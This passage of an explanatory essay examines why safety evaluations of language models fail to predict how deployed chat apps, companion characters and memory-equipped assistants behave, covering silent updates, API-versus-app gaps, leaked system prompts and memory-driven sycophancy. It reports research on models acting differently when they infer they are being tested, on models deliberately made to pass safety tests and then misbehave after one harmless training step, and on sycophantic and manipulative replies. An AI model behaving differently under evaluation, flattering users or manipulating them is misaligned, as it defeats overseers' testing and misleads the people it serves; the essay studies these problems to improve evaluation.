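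Evaluators could make test conversations resemble real ones by sampling the product's traffic at random or matching its mix of topics, users and conversation lengths, but most don't have access to that traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* observes that evaluations often use handcrafted or adversarial prompts, and that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. Simulated users are an imperfect substitute for people. Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative techniques in the synthetic dialogues they generated than in conversations with real participants. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

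Suppose an evaluator tests the model behind a companion app on 3,000 turns, each consisting of a user's message and the reply, and finds no manipulative replies. If the turns were independent and the true rate of manipulative replies were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The evaluator can therefore report a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of 0.1 per cent, or 1 manipulative reply in 1,000.

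The test covered small talk, advice and storytelling, but in none of the conversations did the user say goodbye. In the real app, 3 per cent of turns are goodbyes, and the character answers 30 per cent of those by pleading or blaming. Suppose it never manipulates anyone at other times. The overall rate is then

0.03 × 0.30 = 0.009, or 0.9 per cent,

which is nine times the reported bound. For a user who signs off once a day, it means a manipulative farewell about twice a week.

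The evaluator calculated the bound correctly, but it applies only to the kinds of turn in the sample, which included no goodbyes. On average, a random sample of 3,000 turns from the app would have contained about 90 goodbyes and 27 manipulative replies. The chance of it containing no manipulative replies would have been less than one in a billion.

An evaluator who knew about the gap could report a bound that accounts for it. The rate for goodbyes could be anything up to 100 per cent, since there is no evidence on them. The overall bound is then 0.97 × 0.1 per cent plus the full 3 per cent for goodbyes, or about 3.1 per cent. If the evaluator tests 299 goodbyes and finds nothing, the bound for goodbyes drops to 1 per cent and the overall bound to about 0.13 per cent, although combining two 95 per cent bounds in this way guarantees only 90 per cent confidence. Ten per cent more testing has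 tightened the overall bound by a factor of 24, because the added tests covered the conversations for which there had been no evidence.

In practice, the hard part is knowing which situations the test left out. An operator can look for common ones in its logs, while an outsider has to guess. Turns from the same conversation also tend to be alike, so 3,000 turns from 100 long chats provide less information than 3,000 turns from separate chats.

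### Changes after the test

A result stays valid if the operator freezes everything that affects it or repeats the test after each change. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects what users experience and is not publicly disclosed. The change can be to the weights, system prompt, filters or routing rules.

An API name does not reliably identify the model behind it. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the underlying model changed across ten documented releases. The changes were listed in DeepSeek's release notes, but a researcher who had recorded only the name could not say later which version she had tested. Eight of the nine developers in *Silent Updates* publish release notes or changelogs, but only two of them explicitly flag changes that matter for safety.

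A silent update may well improve a product, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the old result still applies. Successive models can differ greatly, for better or worse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how often models try to persuade people of harmful positions when asked. In August 2025, even the model with the lowest rate tried in about a quarter of cases on unambiguously harmful topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 later had rates close to zero on such topics, while Google's Gemini got worse.

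*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves that no black-box test, meaning one that examines only a model's inputs and outputs, can guarantee good behaviour after future updates. The proof starts from a list of forbidden input–output pairs, such as a request for bomb instructions and a helpful answer. A model is aligned if it produces none of these pairs, and robustly aligned if this remains true after one training step on a given set of data, whatever the size of the step. According to the theorem, unlimited queries cannot distinguish a robustly aligned model from one that will misbehave after the step, and this holds even when the training data are harmless.

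Different weights can produce identical behaviour. For example, part of a network might multiply its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix of the right size, leaves every output the same because W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x. But training adjusts the two matrices separately, and the adjustments depend on A.

Two models that give identical outputs can behave differently after the same training. For example, one tiny network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again, while another multiplies by 10 and then by 0.1. Both return their input unchanged, so no query can distinguish them. Suppose each is then trained for one step on the same example, with input 1 and target 0, using a step size of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss. Both weights in the first network become 0.99, so it multiplies its input by about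 0.98. In the second, the weight of 0.1 becomes exactly zero, so the network returns 0 for every input. In a large network, the weights can be chosen so that the original outputs stay the same but particular forbidden answers appear after the training step. The number of answers that can be hidden this way may grow in proportion to the model's hidden parameters.

Bakman and colleagues also trained language models to have this flaw, so that they behaved well before a harmless update and badly after it. The models passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), then failed after a single training step on harmless data. The researchers made these models fragile on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. However, the paper cites earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning weakened safety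 training. The theorem also applies only to tests done before the weights change. Testing again after each update is still a good remedy, but testers need to know when the model has been updated.

This remedy would be harder to apply if models kept learning while in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. Users who push back on a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant might gradually learn to refuse less, even if no one attacked it. The original evaluation would then no longer describe the model in use. According to the same article, the most advanced models do not yet learn this way at scale. The memory features in current products do not change a model's weights.

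### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to look for safety in the model because, with a few exceptions, a safety question has no answer until someone specifies the context of use. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is close and that the reader should click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not in the model's input, so developers could make a model refuse all phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all.

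They make a similar point about disinformation. A model that never states a falsehood could still help a disinformation campaign by summarising true stories that someone else then frames misleadingly. They therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, as email scanners do.

Their essay is mainly about people who misuse AI, and they think the argument applies less strongly to many other failures. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are wrong in any context, and they do not call model testing useless. The argument also seems to hold for manipulation by a product, except that here the operator has the missing context. A model that writes "Thinking of you. Want to talk?" has no information about a rule that sends the message when the user is most likely to buy a subscription.

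Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agrees with several of these points but objects to the blanket claim that safety is not a model property. Cullen means that it sometimes makes sense to put a safeguard in the model. Other safeguards belong in the system or in the setting where people use it, and choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, partly because they answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor focus mostly on where one can judge whether a use is harmful, and Cullen on where to intervene. Training a model to refuse when a system prompt tells it to invent a shortage would help every product built on the model, but it wouldn't show that all of those products are safe. How much model training and testing can do about manipulation depends on how much of the manipulation appears in the text.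 A character that threatens to hurt itself if the user logs off is a problem in almost any setting outside fiction, so training and testing can help a lot there. They can do very little about commission-driven rankings or the timing of notifications.

### Capabilities have a rough ceiling, tendencies do not

Some model results transfer to products much better than others. A strong capability test puts a rough upper bound on what a whole range of products built on the model can do. If a skilled team spends weeks on elicitation and still cannot get a model to plan a complex cyberattack, a company that only adds a system prompt is unlikely to manage it by accident. The bound is rough because somebody may later find a better technique or connect the model to tools or data that the evaluators lacked.

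Measuring a tendency in one configuration gives no upper bound on that tendency in another, however many turns the evaluator collects. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a million test replies under one prompt would have given a very precise estimate for that prompt but no upper bound on the tendency under the other.

A capability test is reassuring only when the model fails at the task. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques when told to, and in most of the experiments it shifted people's views or choices more than the cards did. Once a model can manipulate, the important question is how often a given product does so, which is a tendency rather than a capability. The maximum influence is also uncertain, because influence depends partly on the relationship. A few exchanges with a stranger don't show how much a character could influence someone after six months of daily conversation, with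 a store of personal facts to draw on.

### What model evidence does support

Model evaluations are still useful for making decisions about products. An operator choosing between two models can run the same test on both and reject the one that manipulates more, although the ranking could change under the operator's own system prompt. Repeating the test before switching to a new version can show whether it does worse than the old one, as happened with Gemini in FAR.AI's comparison.

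A bad result deserves more weight than a good one. If a model guilt-trips users under plain instructions, it does so in at least one ordinary configuration, so it is reasonable to ask the operator for evidence that its filters or instructions prevent this. A good result is not a comparable reason to stop asking for that evidence.

Operators can also make a model result more relevant to their product by removing, one at a time, the assumptions needed to apply it. The shop with the heater assistant could keep the same model snapshot, run the test with its own system prompt and product data, and use a random sample of real customer questions. It would then have good evidence about the assistant's replies for as long as it changes nothing. The shop would still need to separately test the order of the heaters on the screen and any advertising around them.

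### Who has to test what under the AI Act

The EU AI Act follows the same division between models and products. A general-purpose model is not yet an AI system under the Act. It becomes part of one when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The main duties fall as follows:

| What the duty covers | Who bears it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Its developer | Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model |
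| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Its developer | In addition, under Article 55: evaluating the model, including adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents |
| Any AI system | Whoever supplies it or uses it professionally | The Article 5 bans, including those on manipulation |
| A high-risk AI system | Mainly its provider, with some duties for professional users | Risk management, testing and monitoring after release |
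| A system that talks to people | Its provider | Making clear that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |

A company such as OpenAI, which develops a model and also runs a product on it, has duties for both. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system, or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, takes over the duties of a provider.

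Abraham and Bucknall argue that obligations apply mainly to the model, while many changes after release happen in the layers around it. They also find that terms such as "substantial modification" lack clear behavioural thresholds. The European Commission has offered an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it deals mainly with fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt could triple the rate of manipulative replies without any training.

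They propose tying duties to three kinds of change. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, and a measurable drift in the answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Companies would also have to record any change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or a routing rule, in a disclosure log within a set time. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and they concede that companies might tune their systems to the fixed prompts.

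A shop could currently build its heater assistant on a thoroughly evaluated model and write a system prompt that favours the heaters with the highest commission. The developer's evaluation under Article 55 would not have included that prompt. The shop would still have to comply with Article 5, but because a shopping assistant will usually fall outside the high-risk categories, the Act would not generally require the shop to test the assistant for manipulation before launch.

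## The interface and the operator's instructions

A shop that tells its assistant to favour high-commission heaters plainly changes how the model behaves. It is less obvious how much an ordinary chat assistant, run by the company that trained the model, differs from the same model behind an API. Three teams published studies in 2026 that compared the two systems' replies to identical messages, and they found gaps in both directions.

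### Identical questions through the API and the app

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared seven chat systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the closest matching API models. Six of their nine benchmarks cover general abilities such as arithmetic and common sense, and the other three measure social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy. The team sent every question through both the chat interface and the API five times.

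Because operators can change a model at any time, the team's software opened all the chat windows, waited until every session was ready and then sent the question to the apps and APIs within seconds of each other. Each question started a new chat in a browser with no history. The researchers turned off memory and web search, but Gemini's search can't be turned off, so they told the model not to use it. They converted all the replies to plain text and scored them with the same software.

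The seven systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through their APIs than in their apps (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Every system did worse in the app, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. The apps were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8 per cent of the time in the apps and 96.9 per cent through the APIs.

The largest gap between the API and the app was in sycophancy. That test uses 100 pairs of posts based on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. In each pair, one post is by a writer who did nothing wrong according to the forum's users, and the other tells the story from the opposite side, so that the writer is at fault. A system that tells both writers they are in the right is agreeing with whoever asks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 27.4 per cent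 of pairs through the API and 55.8 per cent in the app, a gap of 28.4 points. The average across all seven systems was 21 per cent through the APIs and 33 per cent in the apps. On the other eight benchmarks, the gap averaged about 2.4 points.

The gap between API and app scores was not consistent enough to preserve the systems' ranking, which matters to a buyer choosing between them. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. GPT-5.3 Instant was the most sycophantic of the seven systems through the API but the third least sycophantic in the apps. Some of these changes in rank are unimportant, because the correlation tended to be low where all the systems scored almost the same. Wang and colleagues also advise against using their data to compare companies, since the subscription plans differed.

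The researchers could match apps to API models only by name. If an app ran a different snapshot of the model, part of the gap comes from the model rather than the layers around it. In either case, the API score described the app poorly.

The team tested one subscription plan per company, which for ChatGPT was Enterprise, a business plan. Memory was off and each chat had only one message, so the results are weak evidence about a free user with a year of stored conversations. The gap could be larger or smaller for that user.

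### When the app behaves better than the API

Longer conversations on more dangerous subjects produced a different pattern. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5, half in ChatGPT and half through the API. The 14 opening messages included vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and pseudo-scientific theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand.

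Two research assistants graded the replies for four harmful behaviours: sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and giving harmful advice. They also looked for four helpful ones: pushing back, calming the user, moving to a safer topic and suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the score was the average total per turn.

GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API as in ChatGPT. In ChatGPT it also suggested outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and ChatGPT showed somewhat more harmful behaviour and less helpful behaviour than the API.

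An API test would therefore have made GPT-4o look worse, and GPT-5 look better, than they were in ChatGPT, exaggerating the improvement between them. The improvement in ChatGPT was still large, with GPT-5 scoring about a third as high as GPT-4o for harmful behaviour, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn.

A system prompt or filter may have restrained GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but the study can't identify the cause. The restraint was also incomplete, since in one ChatGPT conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower memo about tampered vials and then a fake official denial.

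In ChatGPT, the two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and then less and less often, while GPT-5 did so more and more often until near the end. A user whose delusion deepens over an hour probably needs GPT-5's pattern more, and a test that sends single messages can't distinguish the two patterns.

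GPT-5's behaviour through the API also seems to have reversed within two months. Kirgis and colleagues took their opening messages from SpiralBench, a benchmark whose creator had tested the same endpoint, "gpt-5-chat-latest", in August 2025. Those conversations contained roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October the team found a difference of similar size in the opposite direction. GPT-5 itself graded both sets. GPT-4o's API results barely changed over the same period, so a change to GPT-5 is a more likely explanation than a difference in procedure. If the team had compared ChatGPT with the August endpoint, it might have concluded that the app was safer.

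The graders often disagreed. Their scores correlated at 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. The main results were the same with every grader, including GPT-5. But each condition had only 14 conversations, so GPT-4o's large gap is more convincing than GPT-5's small one. The team used temporary chats on paid Plus accounts, so this study also leaves out memory.

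### Search can reverse the result

Both comparisons left out web search, which many people use every day. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* compares GPT-5.3 Instant in logged-out ChatGPT and through the API, with search on and off. The researchers asked 401 questions three times in each condition. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test.

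With search off, the app was less accurate than the API by 2.8 points on BBQ and 2.6 points on SafetyBench. Turning search on lowered accuracy in every case. On SafetyBench, the API's accuracy fell from 88.5 to 80.6 per cent and the app's only from 85.9 to 84.4 per cent, so the app became more accurate than the API.

Wang and colleagues also ran BBQ on GPT-5.3 Instant with search off, and the app scored slightly higher than the API (93.9 against 91.5 per cent). The two teams used different samples of questions, and one used Enterprise accounts while the other used no account. Either difference might explain the conflicting results. Claims about "ChatGPT" are therefore hard to check without the account type, search setting and date.

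Search also affects where the information comes from. Only about 4 per cent of all the web pages cited in the answers to a question appeared both in the app and through the API. ChatGPT listed further sources in a side panel, which the API did not return. It matters to the woman choosing a heater whether the advice rests on an independent test or a retailer's page. An auditor who checked the sources through the API would mostly have read different pages from those she was shown.

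The app also gave explanations more often than the API. With search off, 39 per cent of the API's SafetyBench replies consisted only of the chosen option, compared with 1.5 per cent of the app's. Accuracy scores don't measure these explanations, although any manipulation would more likely be in them than in the choice of option.

Only six of 4,812 replies were refusals, and they involved four questions. Just one question led to a refusal both in the app and through the API. Three of the four produced a refusal in only one of three attempts, so a user could have got an answer by asking again.

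### Adding the published system prompt doesn't recreate the app

If the system prompt accounted for the difference between app and API, evaluators could add it to their API requests instead of testing the app. Wang and colleagues tried this for the five systems whose prompts were public. The mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature and the amount of reasoning did not reliably close the gap either, though the team tried this on only two benchmarks, neither of which was the sycophancy test.

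The sycophancy results suggest that system prompts do make a difference. The table below shows the percentage of pairs in which each system sided with both writers.

| System | API | API with published system prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4 | Not tested | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8 | 12.0 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast mode | 14.2 | 44.1 | 33.2 |
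| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 13.4 | Not tested | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.4 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15.2 | 26.6 | 24.4 |

The published prompt tripled Gemini's rate in fast mode, taking it well past the app's. It nearly halved the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, moving it further from the app's, which was already higher than the API's. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking's rate ended up close to its app's. The average gap hardly changed because the prompts moved some results towards the app and others away from it.

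The published prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and the apps may contain other layers that affect their behaviour. On a common-sense test, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 88 per cent through the API and 63 per cent with the published prompt added, but the ChatGPT app scored 91 per cent. This is some evidence that the app was not simply running the API model with that prompt.

The prompts brought the API's consistency close to that of the apps. Haiku was not among the five systems, so the cause of its 28.4-point gap remains unknown.

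### What leaked system prompts contain

The Google DeepMind experiments showed that system prompts can also make a model more manipulative. But the researchers wrote those prompts themselves, so the result doesn't show what operators put in theirs.

*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial products, taken from public collections of prompts disclosed by companies or leaked. A language model first marked passages that might protect users or work against them, under eight headings such as truthfulness, privacy and manipulation. Trained annotators then removed weak suggestions and added passages the model had missed. Three experts made the final decisions, and a passage counted as problematic only if all three agreed.

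The final count was 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. Of the 88 products, 34 (38.6 per cent) had at least one problematic instruction. One prompt instructed the model to work the user's information into replies "subtly" and without explanation. Another contained the line "I cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking."

The largest share of products, 18.2 per cent, had a problem under the heading of user agency and manipulation, but a recurring reason was that coding assistants and other agents had instructions to act without asking for confirmation. That may be reckless, but it isn't manipulation in the sense used here, so these figures don't show how many products have instructions to manipulate people.

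The count omits some of the instructions most relevant to companion apps. The experts put "Never end or suggest ending the conversation" in a separate grey area, with 28 other passages. The method also excludes instructions that define a product's basic function, so it might not assess an instruction to act as the user's devoted girlfriend in an app sold as a virtual girlfriend.

All but one of the products had some protective instructions, though only 21 covered all eight headings. The number of these instructions in OpenAI's main chat assistant grew from 25 with GPT-4o to 83 with GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the number in Anthropic's grew similarly. But the count doesn't measure how much the instructions protect users, since sixty protective sentences may not make up for one instruction to keep a lonely user talking.

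Reading a prompt can reveal what the operator wanted, which testing replies usually can't. An instruction never to end a conversation is strong evidence of an aim that outsiders would otherwise have to infer. Prompts can also matter in court. Lin and colleagues cite a case in Shanghai in which two developers went to prison for rewriting a companion app's system prompts to get around its ethical limits.

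But a model may not follow an instruction, and this audit did not measure behaviour. To find out how a sentence in the instructions affects behaviour, a researcher would have to run the same model on the same messages with and without that sentence.

It is also uncertain whether all the texts are genuine. Only 50 of the 88 prompts had a counterpart in another collection, and 22 of those overlapped with their counterpart by more than 70 per cent. A genuine prompt can still have low overlap, since companies revise their prompts and collectors sometimes save only part of them. The sample covers mostly general assistants and coding tools, and leaves out Replika and Character.AI.

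### One model, many characters

A companion platform can run thousands of characters on one model, each with its own system prompt. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out that developers' safety evaluations typically cover only a few fixed roles, such as a helpful assistant.

The researchers built a companion platform on which GPT-4.1 played every character. They based the characters on 500 popular ones from Character.AI, and each character's prompt described its personality, backstory and typical scenes. The participants, 102 adults who already used companion apps, chatted with characters of their choice for seven days and then stopped for seven. They rated their mood with an emoji three times on each day of use, and completed a depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two weeks.

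The characters generally went along with violent or insulting messages. A villain called Sukuna cheered on a user who described cutting someone to pieces. The characters tended to refuse explicit sexual requests and hateful messages, but they did so in character. For example, a character called Angel Dust turned down a sexual request with a joke. So some of the model's safety training seems to have remained effective during the role-play.

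One user asked a chatbot playing Walter White, the drug dealer from *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and the character chose death. That answer is faithful to the series, but dangerous for a user who fears arrest and is thinking of suicide. Deng and colleagues warn that the system couldn't reliably tell the two situations apart. Testing GPT-4.1 as a helpful assistant would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

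The researchers also compared the character's roles across four groups of participants, divided by their levels of depression, loneliness and anxiety. Mood rose by 0.25 to 0.75 points in every group when the character was a mentor or a supportive friend. With romantic companions, the change ranged from a rise of 0.82 points in the mainly anxious group to a fall of 0.12 points among people who scored high on all three problems. The fall was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

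This is weak evidence that romantic characters make vulnerable people feel worse, because the participants chose their own characters. People who already feel low may be more likely to choose a romantic character, and might have felt worse after talking to a mentor too. A study that assigned characters at random would separate the role's effect from the user's choice. It would also need more people, as one of the four groups had only ten members.

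That same group, people with mild distress, had lower depression scores after the week of use and higher ones a week after stopping. This could mean the relief was temporary, but the study had no comparison group without a companion. The reported statistics are also inconsistent, because a Z value of 1.05 normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, and the paper gives 0.04.

Counting risky messages would have been misleading. An automated filter, followed by human checks, flagged 24.1 per cent of the healthiest participants' exchanges and between 6 and 12 per cent of those in the other groups. Much of the flagged material was fictional violence. In one exchange flagged as harassment, a user and a Spider-Man character called the rich "fat cats".

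Interviews with 16 other users suggest that a character can also lead a conversation where the user doesn't want it to go. One said characters became "too sexual or suggestive when I was not looking for that". Another said a harsh character's replies made them angrier and more likely to be blunt with people afterwards.

Neither part of the study measured manipulation directly. The study recommends that developers test their models with a wide range of characters and disclose the failures, and that platforms test the characters they offer.

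### What a transcript leaves out

Even the studies that tested the apps themselves looked mostly at text. Wang and colleagues removed buttons, labels and citation controls before scoring, and Kirgis and colleagues graded the wording of each reply. This allows a fair comparison with an API, but it leaves out parts of the product that could influence people. None of these experiments varied notifications, suggested replies, voice, avatars, streaks or defaults, so they provide no estimate of their effects.

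Suggested replies can even make a transcript misleading. Suppose a user types "Good night", and the app shows her two buttons, "Wait, tell me more" and "Just five more minutes". If she taps one, the transcript records its text as her own message. A grader would think she had changed her mind, and would not know that the app had written the message and given her no button for leaving. To judge the exchange, the grader needs a record of every option on the screen.

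Notifications cause a similar problem. A transcript may begin with the user's "Hi", as if she had started the conversation, when she was replying to a notification on her lock screen. The log has to include any notifications the app sent before the user opened the app.

When a product uses a voice or an avatar, a transcript records the character's words but not how it delivered them. "Oh, you're going already?" can sound cheerful or hurt, and an animated face can look sad as the user moves to close the app. Evaluators need to record the sound and screen to capture these differences.

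A streak counter can discourage a user from taking a day off even if the character never mentions the streak. Default settings don't appear in the conversation either. An evaluator has to photograph a new account's settings before changing anything, and should be wary of results from accounts where a researcher first switched features off.

Interface elements can also protect people. Some companion platforms remind users that the character isn't human or tell them how long they have been chatting. Deng and colleagues cite work arguing that repeating such reminders may not help everyone and could create new risks, so operators should test these features as well. Their own platform had an unusual pop-up that asked users about their mood during the chat. Because every participant saw it, the study can't show whether being asked changed how people felt.

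To isolate the effect of one element, an experimenter would show it to a random half of users and keep the model, the system prompt and everything else constant. Suppose half of all users normally close the app within a minute of saying goodbye. The experiment would need about 1,600 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 45 per cent. A large operator could recruit that many in an afternoon, but an outside researcher would have to find them and would usually have no way to change the app.

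Some elements may matter only in combination. A character's sad farewell might have little effect if there is a "Good night" button below it, and removing the button might have little effect if the farewell is cheerful. Testing this takes four groups, one for each combination of a sad or cheerful farewell with or without the button.

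## Memory and account type

The teams that compared chat apps with APIs turned memory off, used temporary chats or stayed logged out, so their results show how an app answers without information about the user's history or account. For a regular user, the operator has stored notes and assigned a class, such as teenager or adult, free or paid. Either the notes or the class can change the answer to an identical question.

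### How a memory system works

A model keeps nothing between requests, so an operator that wants continuity has to include information from earlier conversations in the prompt. Including every conversation in full would be slow and expensive, and eventually the text would no longer fit. Memory systems therefore store short notes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory systems for developers, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The systems differ in detail but broadly follow the same steps.

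1. Extraction: a language model reads the conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping. "I've just moved and the landlord won't fix the heating" might become "User rents a flat with broken heating."
2. Storage: the software saves the note under the user's account, sometimes merging it with older ones. Mem0 keeps plain text, MemOS adds details such as the date, and Zep links its notes in a graph.
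3. Retrieval: when the user writes again, the software fetches stored notes, usually by searching for those that bear on the new message.
4. Insertion: the software adds these notes to the prompt, often as a bulleted list, with a sentence or two on how the model should use them.

Errors can enter at every step. Extraction can drop a "maybe", storage can keep an old address, retrieval can fetch something irrelevant, and the final answer can present a passing remark as a settled fact. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, covers four ways of handling a retrieved note: ignoring it, limiting its influence, updating it and using it. An assistant advising the woman with the freezing flat should use the note that money is tight, update her address and ignore her taste in films. If she once praised a brand of heater, that is a reason to include it in the comparison but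 not to call it the best.

### Memory profiles from real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) began by collecting real conversations, because invented users are a poor guide to what real people reveal over time. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked their everyday questions to a chatbot set up for the study and running on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. A language model then condensed each student's history into a memory profile.

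The researchers presented ten personal conflicts to five models, with and without this material. The conflicts came from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that Wang and colleagues also used, and the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its classifications matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5 per cent of a sample of 300.

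| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |

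The changes are regression estimates in percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly cleared the user in under a third of its replies without a memory profile and in roughly three quarters with one.

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from, possibly because a profile concentrates personal information. But the researchers also inserted the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suspect such instructions matter more than the facts about the user. Some of the effect of context didn't depend on personal information. When the researchers replaced a student's history with unrelated machine-written conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

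The Llama figures are the least reliable, because the model produced gibberish with 38 per cent of the students' histories and the researchers had to leave those out. GPT 5.1 did not become more agreeable when given a profile, so the effect is not universal, although the model started from a rate of 41 per cent.

A second experiment measured whether models slanted political explanations towards the user's views. The students rated explanations of ten US policy topics, such as immigration and taxes, from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. Past conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could work out a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved towards that student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The same app may therefore slant its explanations for some users but not for those who never discuss politics.

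Jain and colleagues could not test the memory of commercial chatbots because the companies do not offer it through their APIs. They used profiles to imitate it, following a simple published method that may be cruder than what the companies use.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

An assistant may be right to agree more once it has information about the user, because some claims are true and some questions depend on what the user wants. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), working at Meta, account for this in the test they built for *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Their language-model grader marks a reply as inappropriate agreement only when the reply fails to challenge a claim that called for correction. The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

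The test consists of 3,298 messages for invented users. Each contains a claim that the researchers labelled in advance, for instance as false or contested. The messages vary in subject (five kinds), type of pressure (seven, including flattery and hostility), stakes (two levels) and how open the user seems to disagreement (three levels), which makes 210 combinations. Fourteen models answered the messages under 13 conditions, which varied the mix of user profile and earlier conversation.

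This design separates several things that come together in a real product:

| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A profile of this user | +6.97 points |
| A profile of a different user | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| A long personal conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| This user's profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
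| This user's profile, then a long personal conversation of hers | +3.53 points |

Long text alone did not make the models more agreeable here, whereas Jain and colleagues found that it did in their machine-written conversations. A profile had little effect unless it fit the user, and it had the most effect when placed immediately before the message. Personal conversation raised the rate even when it came from a different invented user, so the chatty, confiding tone may contribute as well as the facts.

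The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all fourteen models, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Because of this range, the average increase of 7 points is a poor predictor for any particular product. The average is also much smaller than the increases Jain and colleagues found in three of their models, probably in part because the two teams used different questions and scoring rules.

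The user's manner mattered more than the profile. Without personal context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent of those from users who seemed open to it. An evaluator whose simulated users are all polite and open-minded will underestimate how often the models agree inappropriately.

The experiment used synthetic users with clear, relevant profiles, so it measures how sensitive models are to a profile, not how often people encounter inappropriate agreement in an app whose notes are sparse or out of date.

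### How an error outlives its correction

Unlike these two studies, Bensal and colleagues used a commercial memory system, and they found larger effects on some questions. They took 398 multiple-choice questions on science and medicine and 200 two-option moral dilemmas. For each question or dilemma, a language model invented a user with a plausible wrong belief, such as that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA (it pairs with thymine). Two models then acted out a short conversation in which the user stated the belief and the assistant politely corrected it. Finally, a model answered the original question using either the full conversation or a memory system's notes on it.

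Their measure of sycophancy is

P(yᵢ = yᵢ* | yᵢ⁰ = ŷᵢ),

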